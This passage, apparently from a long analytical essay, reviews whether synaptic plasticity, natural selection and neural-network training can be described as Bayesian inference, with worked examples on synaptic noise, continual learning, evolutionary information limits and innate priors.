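Engineers don't normally add the noise that this update requires, but brains have plenty of it. Kappel and colleagues cite experiments in which the spines that carry many synapses changed size continually, even without signals passing through them. In the adult visual cortex, a significant share of the contact points on nerve fibres appeared or disappeared within a week. On their theory, the brain represents its uncertainty through these changes, which would be damage for it to repair if learning meant settling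 on the best weights.

The two theories differ on what happens at a well-trained synapse. In the model of Aitchison and colleagues, when the presynaptic neuron fires often, uncertainty about the synapse's weight shrinks and the synapse learns more slowly. In the basic version of Kappel and colleagues' theory, all synapses have the same learning rate, and the noise never decreases. The first theory explains fluctuations from one spike to the next and the second explains changes over hours and days, so they could both be true of the same brain.

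However, constant fluctuation is weak evidence of sampling from a posterior. Any noisy quantity that is pulled back towards a typical value will fluctuate, and only noise of the right strength gives the posterior. In the one-weight example, a synapse with twice the right noise variance would fluctuate with a variance of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Kappel and colleagues allow for this by including a temperature, as in the work on cold posteriors, and suggest that the brain adjusts it according to an animal's age, surroundings and behaviour. They may well be right, but unless someone measures the temperature independently, a mismatch between the fluctuations and the posterior can't refute the theory. The exact rule is also difficult to use in practice because it needs the slope for all past experience at once, and the version that uses only the current input isn't guaranteed to converge to the posterior.

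### Saving energy produces the same pattern

Synapses may also be noisy simply because reliability takes energy. In *Signatures of Bayesian inference emerge from energy-efficient synapses*, Malkin, O'Donnell and colleagues (2024) examined what would follow if brains used that energy where it helped most. Their work is the main challenge to Aitchison's model, although Aitchison was one of the researchers.

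A synapse sends its signal by releasing vesicles, which are small packets of a chemical, and each vesicle has only some probability of being released. Using more vesicles or releasing them with a higher probability makes the synapse more reliable, but both take energy. Malkin and colleagues considered four ways the energy used might depend on σ, the standard deviation of the synapse's response. They then trained networks with noisy weights to recognise handwritten digits. Training adjusted the mean and the noise of every weight to minimise the sum of the task error, the energy used for reliability, and a penalty on large weights.

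In the trained networks, energy went to the weights that mattered most to the task, and the others stayed noisy. The less variable synapses tended to have busier inputs and lower learning rates, as the Bayesian model predicts. Both patterns have some support from real synapses. The mouse recordings show the link between lower variability and busier inputs. For the link with lower learning rates, Malkin and colleagues point to experiments on slices of visual cortex, in which the more reliable synapses strengthened less after stimulation.

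A short calculation shows why the two theories are so hard to tell apart. Close to the best value of a weight, noise with variance v raises the average error by ½Hv, where H is the curvature of the error and so measures how important the weight is. If the energy cost is proportional to 1/σ^ρ, the total is lowest when v is proportional to H^(−2/(2+ρ)). The variational objective from earlier has an entropy term in place of the energy cost, and is lowest when v = 1/H (ignoring the prior). A cost that rises very gently with reliability therefore gives nearly the Bayesian answer. For a neuron that simply adds up its inputs, the importance of a weight is proportional to how often its input fires, which gives a slope for each mechanism:

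| Source of the energy cost | ρ | Variance of a weight 100 times as important | Slope against firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pumping out calcium | 1/2 | 40 times smaller | −0.80 |
| Maintaining vesicle membranes | 2/3 | 32 times smaller | −0.75 |
| Holding vesicles in place | 4/3 | 16 times smaller | −0.60 |
| Transporting vesicles | 2 | 10 times smaller | −0.50 |

The slope in the mouse recordings was −0.62, with a margin of about 0.4. It is compatible with all four mechanisms and with the Bayesian model's slope of −0.5.

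By Bayes' rule, evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well doesn't change their relative odds. The mouse data still count against theories in which a synapse's variability is unrelated to its firing rate, but they no longer favour the theory that synapses represent their uncertainty over the theory that they save energy. Malkin and colleagues see two mutually exclusive possibilities: evolution may have arrived at a form of Bayesian inference by saving energy, or the brain may only look Bayesian because it is efficient.

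The energy account has a weak point in the second pattern, because the link between reliability and slow learning depends partly on the choice of optimizer. Malkin and colleagues trained their networks with a version of Adam, which automatically takes smaller steps for weights with large slopes, and important weights tend to have large slopes. They acknowledge that this is an assumption, and justify it by the success of such optimizers in machine learning. A brain might protect its important synapses for some other reason. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* describes another energy-saving model in which reliable synapses change less, to preserve old memories.

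Malkin and colleagues say that to decide between the two accounts, researchers need to find out whether later stages of the brain use the information about uncertainty that the noise could carry. Another possible test would be to make the feedback less reliable without changing the task or the firing rates. In the synapse model, the settled variance is proportional to √F, so quadrupling the feedback variance should eventually double the variance of a synapse's responses. If the noise only saves energy, it should stay the same as long as an error in the synapse's weight does as much harm as before. The experiment would be difficult because neuroscientists don't know exactly what the feedback signal is.

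*Synapses learn to utilize stochastic pre-synaptic release* (Kappel and Tetzlaff, 2024) proposes that the same noise represents uncertainty about what the receiving neuron is doing, rather than about the right weight. If this is right, synapses do represent and use uncertainty, but their variability doesn't measure how much they have left to learn.

### The same rule in a machine

A rule very like the one Aitchison and colleagues proposed works well in artificial networks, whether or not real synapses follow it. *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks* (Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues, 2025) develops the rule for *continual learning*, in which a network learns one task after another and can't go back to old data. Ordinary networks do badly at this because training on a new task overwrites the weights that the old ones depended on.

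A Bayesian learner can use the posterior from the old tasks as the prior for the next, but its variances shrink with every task until the network can hardly learn anything new. Bonnet and colleagues call this catastrophic remembering. Their method, Metaplasticity from Synaptic Uncertainty (MESU), is designed to approximate the posterior given only the most recent N batches of data. An exact update would multiply in the likelihood of each new batch and divide out the likelihood of the oldest. MESU no longer has the oldest batch, so it assumes that all batches contributed equally and removes an average share. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in practice.

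In the one-weight example, each observation adds 1 to the precision, and forgetting removes 1/N of what the earlier observations contributed. With N = 4, the precision climbs towards 5 and levels off, however many observations follow. The learner then stays as uncertain as one that has seen only four observations without forgetting, and just as ready to revise its estimate.

For a weight with mean m and variance v, the rule for the mean is

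change in m = −v × slope of the loss + v × (prior mean − m) / (N × prior variance)

The variance multiplies the slope, as in the synapse model, and a second term pulls the mean back towards the prior. The main difference is that the pull here weakens as the variance shrinks, while in the synapse model its rate is constant. The rules for the variance are also similar, apart from a factor of two in the forgetting term.

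Bonnet and colleagues tested MESU on three kinds of problem. In one, a network learned to sort photographs of animals into families, such as cats. Each new task used different species from the same families. After three tasks, the MESU network still classified 93% of the first task's animals correctly, compared with 72% for a network trained with SGD. On a fourth set of species that neither network had seen, the MESU network classified 74% correctly, compared with 65% for the SGD network.

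The second problem was a series of 200 tasks, each scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits in a new way. On the five most recent tasks, MESU reached 91.3% accuracy. Two established methods that protect important weights, Elastic Weight Consolidation and Synaptic Intelligence, reached 88.5% and 87.0%, even though they were given the start of each task and MESU wasn't. A Bayesian method without forgetting fell below 70% on the recent tasks but had a higher average than MESU over all 200, so MESU's forgetting is a drawback when very old tasks still matter.

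In the third test, a deeper network learned to classify small colour photographs in eleven successive tasks. MESU had the highest average accuracy and beat the two protective methods on eight of the eleven tasks. Adam did best on the final task, as one would expect, since it does nothing to preserve what the network learned earlier. When the researchers split the tasks into pieces and mixed the pieces together, the two protective methods got much worse and Adam improved, but MESU stayed ahead.

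These results suggest a plausible reason why synapses might track their uncertainty, since an animal must also keep learning in a changing world without losing what it knows, but they don't show that synapses do this. MESU gets the slope for each weight from *backpropagation*, the standard algorithm for working backwards through a network to find how much each weight contributed to the error. The synapse model likewise assumes that a suitable feedback signal reaches every neuron. According to Malkin and colleagues, it is not yet clear whether the brain uses backpropagation.

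If synapses did turn out to follow such a rule, it would help Cannell less than it might seem to. The brain would be Bayesian in the sense that it represents uncertainty about its weights and uses that uncertainty to learn. Ordinary network training is least Bayesian in this sense, because plain SGD keeps no variance and Adam's scale for each weight is a poor estimate of one. The brain's learning would therefore have more in common with MESU or IVON than with the methods that produced most of the AI systems in his table.

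## Natural selection as Bayesian updating, and how fast it learns

Natural selection matches Bayes' rule more closely than synaptic plasticity or SGD does. The simplest model of selection is the same equation as Bayes' rule with the variables renamed. But that model leaves out mutation, sex and chance, and evolution is much harder to describe as inference once they are included.

### Selection with Bayes' labels

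The model is called the *replicator equation*. Suppose a population contains several genotypes, or versions of the genome. Let xᵢ be the share of the population with genotype i, and let wᵢ be its *fitness*, the average number of offspring each carrier leaves. In the next generation,

new xᵢ = xᵢ × wᵢ / w̄

where w̄ is the average fitness of the whole population. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that this has the form of Bayes' rule:

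| Bayes' rule | Replicator equation |
|---|---|
| Prior probability of a hypothesis | Share of a genotype before selection |
| Likelihood | Fitness |
| P(D), the average likelihood | Average fitness |
| Posterior probability | Share of the genotype after selection |

If two genotypes each start with half the population and have fitnesses of 1.1 and 1.0, the fitter one has a share of 0.5 × 1.1/1.05, or 52.4%, after one generation. Dividing by the average fitness, 1.05, cancels any common scale, so it doesn't matter that 1.1 is too large to be a probability. The fitter genotype's odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 1.1 every generation, reaching about 2.6 after ten generations (a share of 72%) and about 97 after 48 (a share of 99%). Selection of this strength takes about 22 generations to multiply the odds by 8, as three heads did in the bag-of-coins example.

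Each generation adds log 1.1 to the log odds. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) applies the same idea to the continuous version of the equation, in which the logarithm of a genotype's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average. Harper also shows that the continuous version follows a natural gradient, the kind of rescaled slope from which Khan and Rue derive their learning rule.

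### Where the match ends

Shalizi claimed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, but not everything that follows the equation is Bayesian updating. Iacovacci (2026) stresses in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that the equation describes any set of quantities that grow in proportion to their size and are then expressed as shares of the total. Two savings accounts with interest rates of 10% and 0% follow it exactly, but we wouldn't call their growth inference.

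Even within biology, selection matches Bayesian updating only in a special case. The likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how probable the learner thinks it is, but the fitness of a genotype often depends on how common it is. Suppose type A has fitness 2 − x and type B has fitness 1 + x, where x is A's share of the population. The rarer type always does better. If A starts at 90%, it falls to 84% in one generation and keeps falling towards an even split. Harper proves that near a stable mixture like this, the KL divergence from the mixture to the current population shrinks every generation. So the population converges to a mix of both types, and neither takes over.

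Mutation causes a different problem because it can produce a genotype that nobody carries. The replicator equation can't do this, just as Bayes' rule can't raise a hypothesis from a prior of zero. Mutation also keeps switching some offspring from one existing genotype to another. If 1% of offspring in the two-genotype example switch type in each direction, the fitter genotype levels off at about 90% of the population.

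Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, showed that a Bayesian could behave in this way too, if they believed the right answer might change between observations. In his model, selection corresponds to updating on the latest evidence, and mutation to allowing for change. He concludes that evolution is more like tracking than learning. Under mild conditions, the influence of old evidence on such a tracker decays exponentially, so a population may carry information only about its recent environment.

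This only partly rescues the Bayesian description, because a tracker's allowance for change is right only if it matches how fast the world changes. If the environment in the example never changes, copying errors keep 10% of the population at the worse genotype without any benefit. Mutation rates can evolve, as Akyıldız notes, but nothing in the equation makes them fit the environment.

Iacovacci prefers to drop the analogy and treat each mutation as an experiment. The parent is the control, the mutant offspring is the treated subject, and selection keeps mutations that don't reduce fitness. He splits the change in average fitness into a part due to selection and a part due to mutation. Once average fitness levels off in his example, selection raises it by about 0.0008 per generation and mutation lowers it by the same amount.

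His account covers asexual organisms in a constant environment, and the experiments are noisier than it suggests. Most good mutations die out by chance. If a new mutant and its descendants each leave a random (Poisson) number of offspring averaging 1.1, while the rest of a large population averages 1.0, the mutation still dies out about 82% of the time.

Chance matters for common genotypes too, an effect called *genetic drift*. In a finite population without mutation, one of two equally fit genotypes eventually takes over by chance. This amounts to becoming certain without any evidence, whereas a Bayesian who started at 50:50 would stay there.

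Sex adds *recombination*, which mixes the parents' genes. Suppose half the population carries versions A and B of two genes, and half carries a and b. After one generation of random mating, if the genes are inherited independently, a quarter of the population carries the new combinations Ab or aB. Recombination resembles the factorized approximation from earlier, because it keeps the share of each version of each gene and gradually removes the correlations between genes. It differs from Bayesian updating, which would not shift a quarter of the probability to new hypotheses just because they combine parts of old ones.

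Finally, fitness measures how well an animal reproduces, not how accurate its beliefs are. If fleeing from a noise lowers an animal's fitness by 1 unit and being caught lowers it by 100, selection favours fleeing whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. The successful animals then behave as if a predator were there, even though it usually isn't.

In some cases, fitness is a likelihood. For example, a plant might make some seeds that survive only in wet years and others that survive only in dry years. A genotype with 70% wet-year seeds then has a fitness proportional to 0.7 in a wet year and 0.3 in a dry year, as if it had predicted a wet year with 70% probability. Selection among such genotypes is Bayesian updating about how often wet years occur. Most traits don't correspond to a prediction that can be scored in this way.

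### Frank's law

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank takes a more general approach in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*. The Price equation divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average = covariance of relative fitness and trait + average of (relative fitness × change from parent to offspring)

Relative fitness is fitness divided by the population average. Say the two genotypes in the example are plants 12 cm and 10 cm tall. Their relative fitnesses are 1.048 and 0.952, so the covariance is 0.048 and the average height rises from 11 cm to 11.048 cm. If all offspring were 0.01 cm shorter than their parents, the second part would be −0.01.

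A covariance is a slope multiplied by a variance. Here relative fitness rises by 0.048 per centimetre, and the variance in height is 1. Frank calls the slope the force and the variance the metric. The second part of the equation becomes the bias, and he adds a noise term:

change = metric × force + bias + noise

He then fits other kinds of learning into the same form:

| Process | Metric | Force | Bias | Noise |
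|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Variances and covariances of traits | Slope of fitness | Changes from parent to offspring | Chance |
| Bayesian updating | Variances and covariances under the current beliefs | Slope of the likelihood, scaled to average 1 | None | None |
| SGD | Learning rate | Slope of performance | None | Choice of batch |
| Adam | Learning rate divided by the typical size of recent slopes | Slope of performance | Momentum | Choice of batch |

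Frank writes that this law is "not an empirical hypothesis", and that at the end of the derivation it is "simply a notational partition of change into specific parts". In his view, its value lies in the connections it reveals.

Some of those connections are useful. Selection uses up the variation it depends on, so it slows down. In the two-genotype example, the variance has fallen to 4% of its starting value by the time the fitter genotype reaches 99%. CMA-ES, an optimization method modelled on evolution, avoids this slowdown by maintaining variation in the directions where progress seems likely. Knowing that variance in a population plays the same role as inverse curvature in an optimizer lets people apply ideas like this across the two fields.

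But the law can't show that two processes learn equally well, because it excludes nothing. A learner whose weights wander at random also obeys it, with all the change counted as noise. So does one that steadily gets worse, if the bias outweighs the force. The force is calculated from the change that took place. When the one-weight learner made its first observation, its mean moved by 1 and its prior variance was 1, so the force was 1, whatever moved the mean. Some effects can also be assigned to more than one term. Frank counts weight decay as bias, while Khan and Rue include it in the loss, which would make it part of the force.

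Like Khan and Rue's rule, the law also covers methods that need very different amounts of compute, so it doesn't support Cannell's comparison.

### Evolving a network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved a more specific result about a single network trained by mutation. At each step, every weight changes by a random amount with variance σ². The network keeps the change if the loss U falls, and keeps it with probability exp(−β × increase in loss) if the loss rises, where a larger β means stricter selection.

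One weight is enough to show what happens when mutations are small. Suppose the loss rises to the right with slope g. A mutation of size ε to the left is always kept, and one to the right is rejected with a probability of about βgε. Without rejections, the average movement would be zero. The rejections remove an average of βgσ²/2 from the movement to the right, which leaves

average change = −(βσ²/2) × slope

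This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, although the procedure never calculates a gradient. Individual runs are noisy. In the one-weight example, starting at w = 0 with β = 1 and σ = 0.01, a typical mutation is about 28 times as large as the average step of 0.00036.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks learning to reproduce a sine wave. In a network with 90 weights, the weights averaged over 1,000 runs were close to those from gradient descent. In a deeper network with 7,489 weights, the average over 100 runs was almost identical to the gradient descent result. As mutations got larger, the averaged weights eventually stopped matching those from gradient descent, though a network could still learn with mutations somewhat above that size.

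The procedure also has a Bayesian interpretation. It is the Metropolis algorithm, a standard way of sampling from a probability distribution, and in the long run it visits each setting of the weights in proportion to exp(−βU). If β = 1 and U is the total loss, this distribution is the posterior, and in the limit of small mutations the procedure becomes the Langevin update described earlier. Watkins's *Precision of adaptation* likewise compares evolution to a Bayesian sampling method.

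Under strict selection, which accepts only mutations that don't increase the loss, the network can't climb out of a local minimum, so it doesn't sample the posterior.

The proof concerns one network that is compared only with its own latest mutant, using an exactly measured loss. The closest equivalent in natural selection is probably a nearly uniform population in which one mutation at a time either spreads or disappears. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, in which networks in a population interact or change their structure, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

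### What it costs to drop the gradient

The equivalence concerns the path the weights take, but mutation can need far more computation to move them along it. Under strict selection, the average step in Whitelam and colleagues' procedure is about 0.4σ long regardless of the number of weights, while the length of the whole mutation grows with the square root of that number. For the network with 7,489 weights, the mutation is about 217 times as long as the average step. For a billion weights, it would be about 79,000 times as long.

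*Evolution strategies* reduce the noise by testing many mutants at once. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the rule used for language models. It adds random perturbations to all the weights, measures the reward each perturbed model earns, and then moves the original weights by

learning rate × average of (normalized reward × perturbation)

An evolution strategy moves the weights towards perturbations that did well and away from ones that did badly. On average, this follows the slope of the reward averaged over a bell curve around the current weights. The Bayesian learning rule uses the same kind of average slope, but an evolution strategy with a fixed spread doesn't learn how much uncertainty to assign to the weights.

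In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) report the first successful use of such a method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. Many researchers had assumed it wouldn't work at that size. According to *Beyond the Best Guess*, it was competitive with reinforcement learning on tasks including mathematical reasoning.

This is surprising, because the estimated slope should be very inaccurate. If the reward were a linear function of a billion weights and the method tested 30 perturbations per step, the random part of each update would be nearly 6,000 times as long as the useful part. The method can still work if most of that random movement doesn't affect the reward, which is plausible for a model with many more weights than the task needs.

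Backpropagation finds the slope for every weight with about three times as much computation as running the network on the same examples. An evolution strategy with 30 perturbations runs the network 30 times and gets a much rougher estimate of the slopes. But it doesn't need a differentiable reward or the memory that backpropagation uses to store intermediate results.

These experiments also compare evolution with a fairly weak form of gradient information. Reinforcement learning estimates the slope of the reward from sampled answers, so its gradients are noisy too. In pretraining, backpropagation computes the exact slope of the loss on each batch. Qiu and colleagues started from models that were already pretrained, so their success doesn't show that evolution could replace gradient descent in pretraining with a similar amount of compute.

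Natural selection also learns without gradients. Its only feedback is births and deaths, which limits how fast information can enter the genome.

### Bits per generation

*On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* recounts that Motoo Kimura was one of the first population geneticists to treat selection as a way of gaining information about the environment. *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a LessWrong post, gives a simple argument often credited to him. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection keeps one child in eight. A *bit* is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities, so choosing one out of eight takes 3 bits. On this argument, selection can add at most 3 bits per generation.

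That would make evolution extremely slow, but the argument treats each survivor as a single choice. In 1999 the physicist David MacKay concluded that a population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation if new variation comes only from mutation. If sexual reproduction also recombines genes, the population can gain on the order of √G bits per generation, where G is the size of the genome.

A simplified model shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version, and fitness depends only on how many good versions an individual has. At first, half of the versions are good. The number of good versions then varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √10,000/2, or 50. If the fitter half of the population survives, the survivors average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, which is about 40 extra good versions. Recombination reshuffles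 the genes and restores the variation, so the next round of selection can add nearly as many.

Progress slows as the bad versions become rare, but the population reaches nearly 10,000 good genes after about 200 generations. By then it has gained about 10,000 bits, an average of 50 per generation. At 1 bit per generation, this would have taken 10,000 generations. Without sex, good mutations in different individuals can't combine, so they compete with each other.

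The model favours sexual reproduction because it assumes that genes act independently, that recombination keeps them uncorrelated, and that chance never eliminates a good version of a gene. The slower limit is also uncertain. An addendum to the LessWrong post reports that a simulation of a sexual population, with four children per pair and the better half surviving, did not match the post's result. When another forum member, Wei Dai, rewrote the program, the amount of information that selection could maintain seemed to grow with the inverse square of the mutation rate. If that held generally, halving the mutation rate would quadruple the amount.

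*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) derives a more general limit. It measures information by comparing evolution with and without selection. If selection reliably fixes one of the four DNA letters at each of n positions, the genome contains 2n bits, because evolution would produce the same letters there if it ran again. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, so it could hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, and probably holds far fewer.

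Their limit on the gain per generation is

gain ≤ k × N × average cost of selection

where N is the population size, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 for sexual reproduction in which selection acts on both parents. The cost measures how unequal the chances of reproducing are. It can't be large, because no organism can have fewer than zero offspring or more than its body allows.

The two-genotype example shows why population size matters. In the first generation, the KL divergence between the shares after and before selection is 0.0016 bits. The limit for 1,000 asexual individuals is 1,000 times that, or 1.6 bits. Most of this is information about the exact make-up of the population. The fitter genotype's share should rise by 2.4 percentage points, while drift typically moves it by 1.6, so selection makes a noticeable difference to the outcome. But the genome of one randomly chosen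 individual has gained only 0.0016 bits. Hledík and colleagues prove that information about individual genomes can't exceed information about the population, and that information about visible traits can't exceed either of these.

The limit is compatible with MacKay's result. Keeping the better half has a selection cost of 1 bit per parent, so the limit allows a sexual population of 1,000 to gain up to 2,000 bits per generation, far more than the 50 in MacKay's model. Hledík and colleagues also find that selection gains the most information for a given selection cost when it acts weakly on each gene. This fits Watkins's view that sexual evolution has a much higher capacity than asexual evolution, but can use that capacity only if a trait is encoded across many genes.

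Bits gained by selection are a poor guide to compute, because neither population size nor inequality in reproduction depends on what an organism's brain does. A population of worms and a population of apes could gain the same number of bits in a generation, although the apes' brains would perform far more operations.

These limits support only part of Cannell's premise that evolution contributes little to large brains because it is slow. Over the roughly 10^11 generations he counts back to single-celled ancestors, even 1 bit per generation would total more than a human genome can hold, so storage and mutation would limit evolution more than speed would. Speed matters more for recent changes. If about 300,000 generations separate people from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, selection could have added about 300,000 bits at MacKay's asexual rate, or 15 million at the average rate in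 the model with 10,000 genes.

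## Innate structure as a prior, and how much data learners need

A few million bits of selected DNA could matter a great deal if they determine what a brain finds easy to learn, even though they may seem few compared with everything a person learns in a lifetime. In Bayesian terms, evolution would then supply the prior, and lifetime learning would update it. In *A Unified Theory of Language*, Worden (2025) takes this view of animals in general, holding that their brains evolved to contain prior probabilities for states of the world, which they revise using what they sense.

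### A prior learned from many lifetimes

Statisticians call this kind of two-level model *hierarchical*. The lower level learns about one case, and the upper level learns what cases are usually like.

The one-weight learner can serve as an example. Suppose each animal has its own best value of w, and that across lifetimes these values follow a bell curve with mean 1.5 and variance 0.25. Selection over many generations could then replace the general prior N(0, 1) with the tuned prior N(1.5, 0.25). With noise of variance 1, the average squared error over many lifetimes is:

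| Observations | General prior | Tuned prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |

At birth the tuned learner is ten times as accurate as the general learner. After four observations each, it is still twice as accurate, and the general learner needs about eight observations to match it. After 100 observations the two are almost equal, so a good prior mainly helps learners that have little data.

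A tuned prior does harm if the world changes. If the right value drops to 0, the tuned learner's error after four observations is 0.63, compared with 0.16 for the general learner. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) describes the same trade-off in animals. A fruit-eating species can evolve a tendency to look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the local groves are.

The tuned prior's mean gives the learner a better starting point than the general prior does. The tuned prior also has a smaller variance, so the learner corrects a fifth of its first error instead of half. A learner that inherited only the starting point would be missing the smaller variance.

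### Learning a starting point in software

Engineers build the same two levels in software and call it *meta-learning*. An outer loop adjusts a network so that an inner loop can learn new tasks more easily. In one popular method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), the outer loop adjusts only the network's starting weights.

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, used MAML to give a network the prior of Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian model, which learns *formal languages*, sets of strings that follow an abstract rule such as "one or more copies of AB". The prior favours languages with short definitions. In each round, McCoy and Griffiths drew a language from this prior, trained a copy of the network on some of its strings, and tested the copy on others. They then changed the original network's starting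 weights so that the next copy would make fewer errors.

After 25,000 rounds of meta-training, the network was tested on 56 languages it had never seen. A standard network needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model to reach a given score. The meta-trained network needed nearly as few as the Bayesian model, although it had the same architecture and learning procedure as the standard one. Worden argues that neural networks learn too slowly to model human language learning. The meta-trained network's performance suggests that this slowness comes from the usual random starting weights, at least for simple languages.

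McCoy and Griffiths also trained both networks on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children. They measured *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely words. The meta-trained network scored 19.67, barely better than the standard network's 19.75. With small networks and a thirty-second of the data, the scores were 51.2 and 57.4. As in the table above, the prior helped more when data were scarce.

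In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) object that good starting weights are not a Bayesian prior, because their influence fades as training continues, whereas a prior keeps influencing the answer however long the learner studies the same data.

The one-weight example shows that a starting point acts as a prior only if training also stops at the right time. The four observations used earlier average 1.81, and with the tuned prior the posterior mean is 1.66, halfway between 1.5 and that average. Suppose gradient descent starts at 1.5 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the average at each step. It reaches 1.66 after about seven steps, so stopping there gives the Bayesian answer. After 50 steps it is at 1.81, and the starting point no longer matters. With 100 observations, training would have to stop after about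 31 steps to give the Bayesian answer.

McCoy and Griffiths trained for only 6 passes through the data on 10 strings and 15 passes on 100. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, they found overfitting in all 56 languages, though it was mild where most of the test strings had also appeared in training. They also criticised the original score because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings. For the language in which n As are followed by n Bs, they trained the network on 1,000 strings with n no higher than 16. It got a perfect score but predicted the end of the string correctly only up to n = 38, whereas the Bayesian model had learned the rule, which works for every n.

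The criticism is fair, but 38 is more than twice the highest n in the training strings, so the network had done more than memorise them. It had learned something like counting, though its count became inaccurate once the strings were long enough.

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, think that the outer loop of meta-training teaches a network to count. They found that meta-training on a single well-chosen language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000. If the network had been learning a prior over languages, it would have put all the probability on that one language and should have done badly on the rest. Favouring complicated languages in meta-training also worked as well as favouring simple ones. The benefit of meta-training disappeared when they replaced the network with a type that can't count.

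Evolution could work similarly, by building useful circuits into a brain without assigning probabilities. Such circuits would make some hypotheses easier to reach than others, which is much of what a prior does. Calling the result Bayesian in a stricter sense would require showing that the learner also weighs its inherited expectations correctly against its data. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* describes a more explicitly Bayesian method, which learns a prior over the weights from a collection of datasets.

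### Whether the genome is too small to matter

Cannell's premise about evolution depends partly on the genome's small capacity. *Lost in translation* points out that all 6 × 10^9 bits of the human genome could specify the brain only if every letter mattered to the brain and none to the rest of the body. Cannell estimates the capacity of a honey bee's brain at 10^10 bits and that of a human brain at 10^15.

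| | Genome | Wiring, by Cannell's estimate | Genome as a share of wiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 2 × 10^8 bits | 10^5 bits | 2,000 times as large |
| Human | 6 × 10^9 bits | 10^15 bits | 1/170,000 |

A worm's genome has far more capacity than it needs to specify every connection between the worm's neurons. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a table with one bit for every possible connection between its 302 neurons takes about 90,000 bits. The human genome is too small to specify every connection in a human brain, though the size of the shortfall depends on what one counts. *Lost in translation* assumes one bit per synapse, for a total of 10^14 bits. Zador counts the 37 bits needed to name the target of each connection, which gives 3.7 × 10^15.

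Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt walks within hours. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and when mothers of one species raise the young of another, the young still dig like their biological parents. He also argues that the genome holds rules for wiring a brain instead of a list of connections. A short rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire any number of neurons into a grid.

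A short inherited rule can replace a large amount of data. Suppose a learner has 10,000 weights, all with the same true value, and makes one observation of each, with a prior variance and noise variance of 1. If it treats the weights as separate, each has a posterior variance of 1/2. If it inherits the rule "these weights are all equal", it can pool its observations, and the variance falls to 1/10,001. Without the rule, it would need 10,000 observations of every weight, or 100 million in total, to be equally sure. Convolutional networks use a similar rule when they apply the same weights to every part of an image.

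Cannell could answer that an ideal learner would discover such a rule without inheriting it. If the learner gave the rule a prior probability of one in a thousand and the true value were 1, a few dozen observations would make the rule the most probable hypothesis. Inheriting a rule that takes K bits to state can save an ideal Bayesian learner only about K bits of evidence, provided the learner considers every rule of that length from the start. But when K is in the millions, no real learner can search through all the possibilities, so an inherited rule can be worth far more than K bits of evidence to a learner with limited computation.

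The comparison with 10^15 bits also understates the genome's relative contribution a little, because it compares inherited information with the space available for learning, much of which may hold little. Cannell's lower estimate for the language a person takes in by the age of 30 is 6 × 10^10 bits, only ten times the capacity of the genome.

The size of the genome is not fixed either. According to Zador, one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours. Our genome might have grown to hold a more detailed innate wiring plan if one had been useful. He suggests that a small genome may be an advantage, because it forces evolution to keep general rules and drop the details.

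### Squeezing a network through a genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea with two networks. The smaller one, which represents the genome, takes the labels of any two neurons in the larger one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers used the small network to set the large network's weights, trained the large network briefly on its task, and then trained the small network to reproduce the improved weights. After repeating this many times, they measured how well the large network performed with weights set by the small network and no further training.

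| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after normal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues report that a network with 3.3 million weights played the video game BeamRider almost perfectly from the first episode, even at about 3,500-fold compression. This is the highest compression they report for these tasks, but a human brain would need about 50 times as much (170,000-fold). They argue that their method should scale well because the smallest possible "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons.

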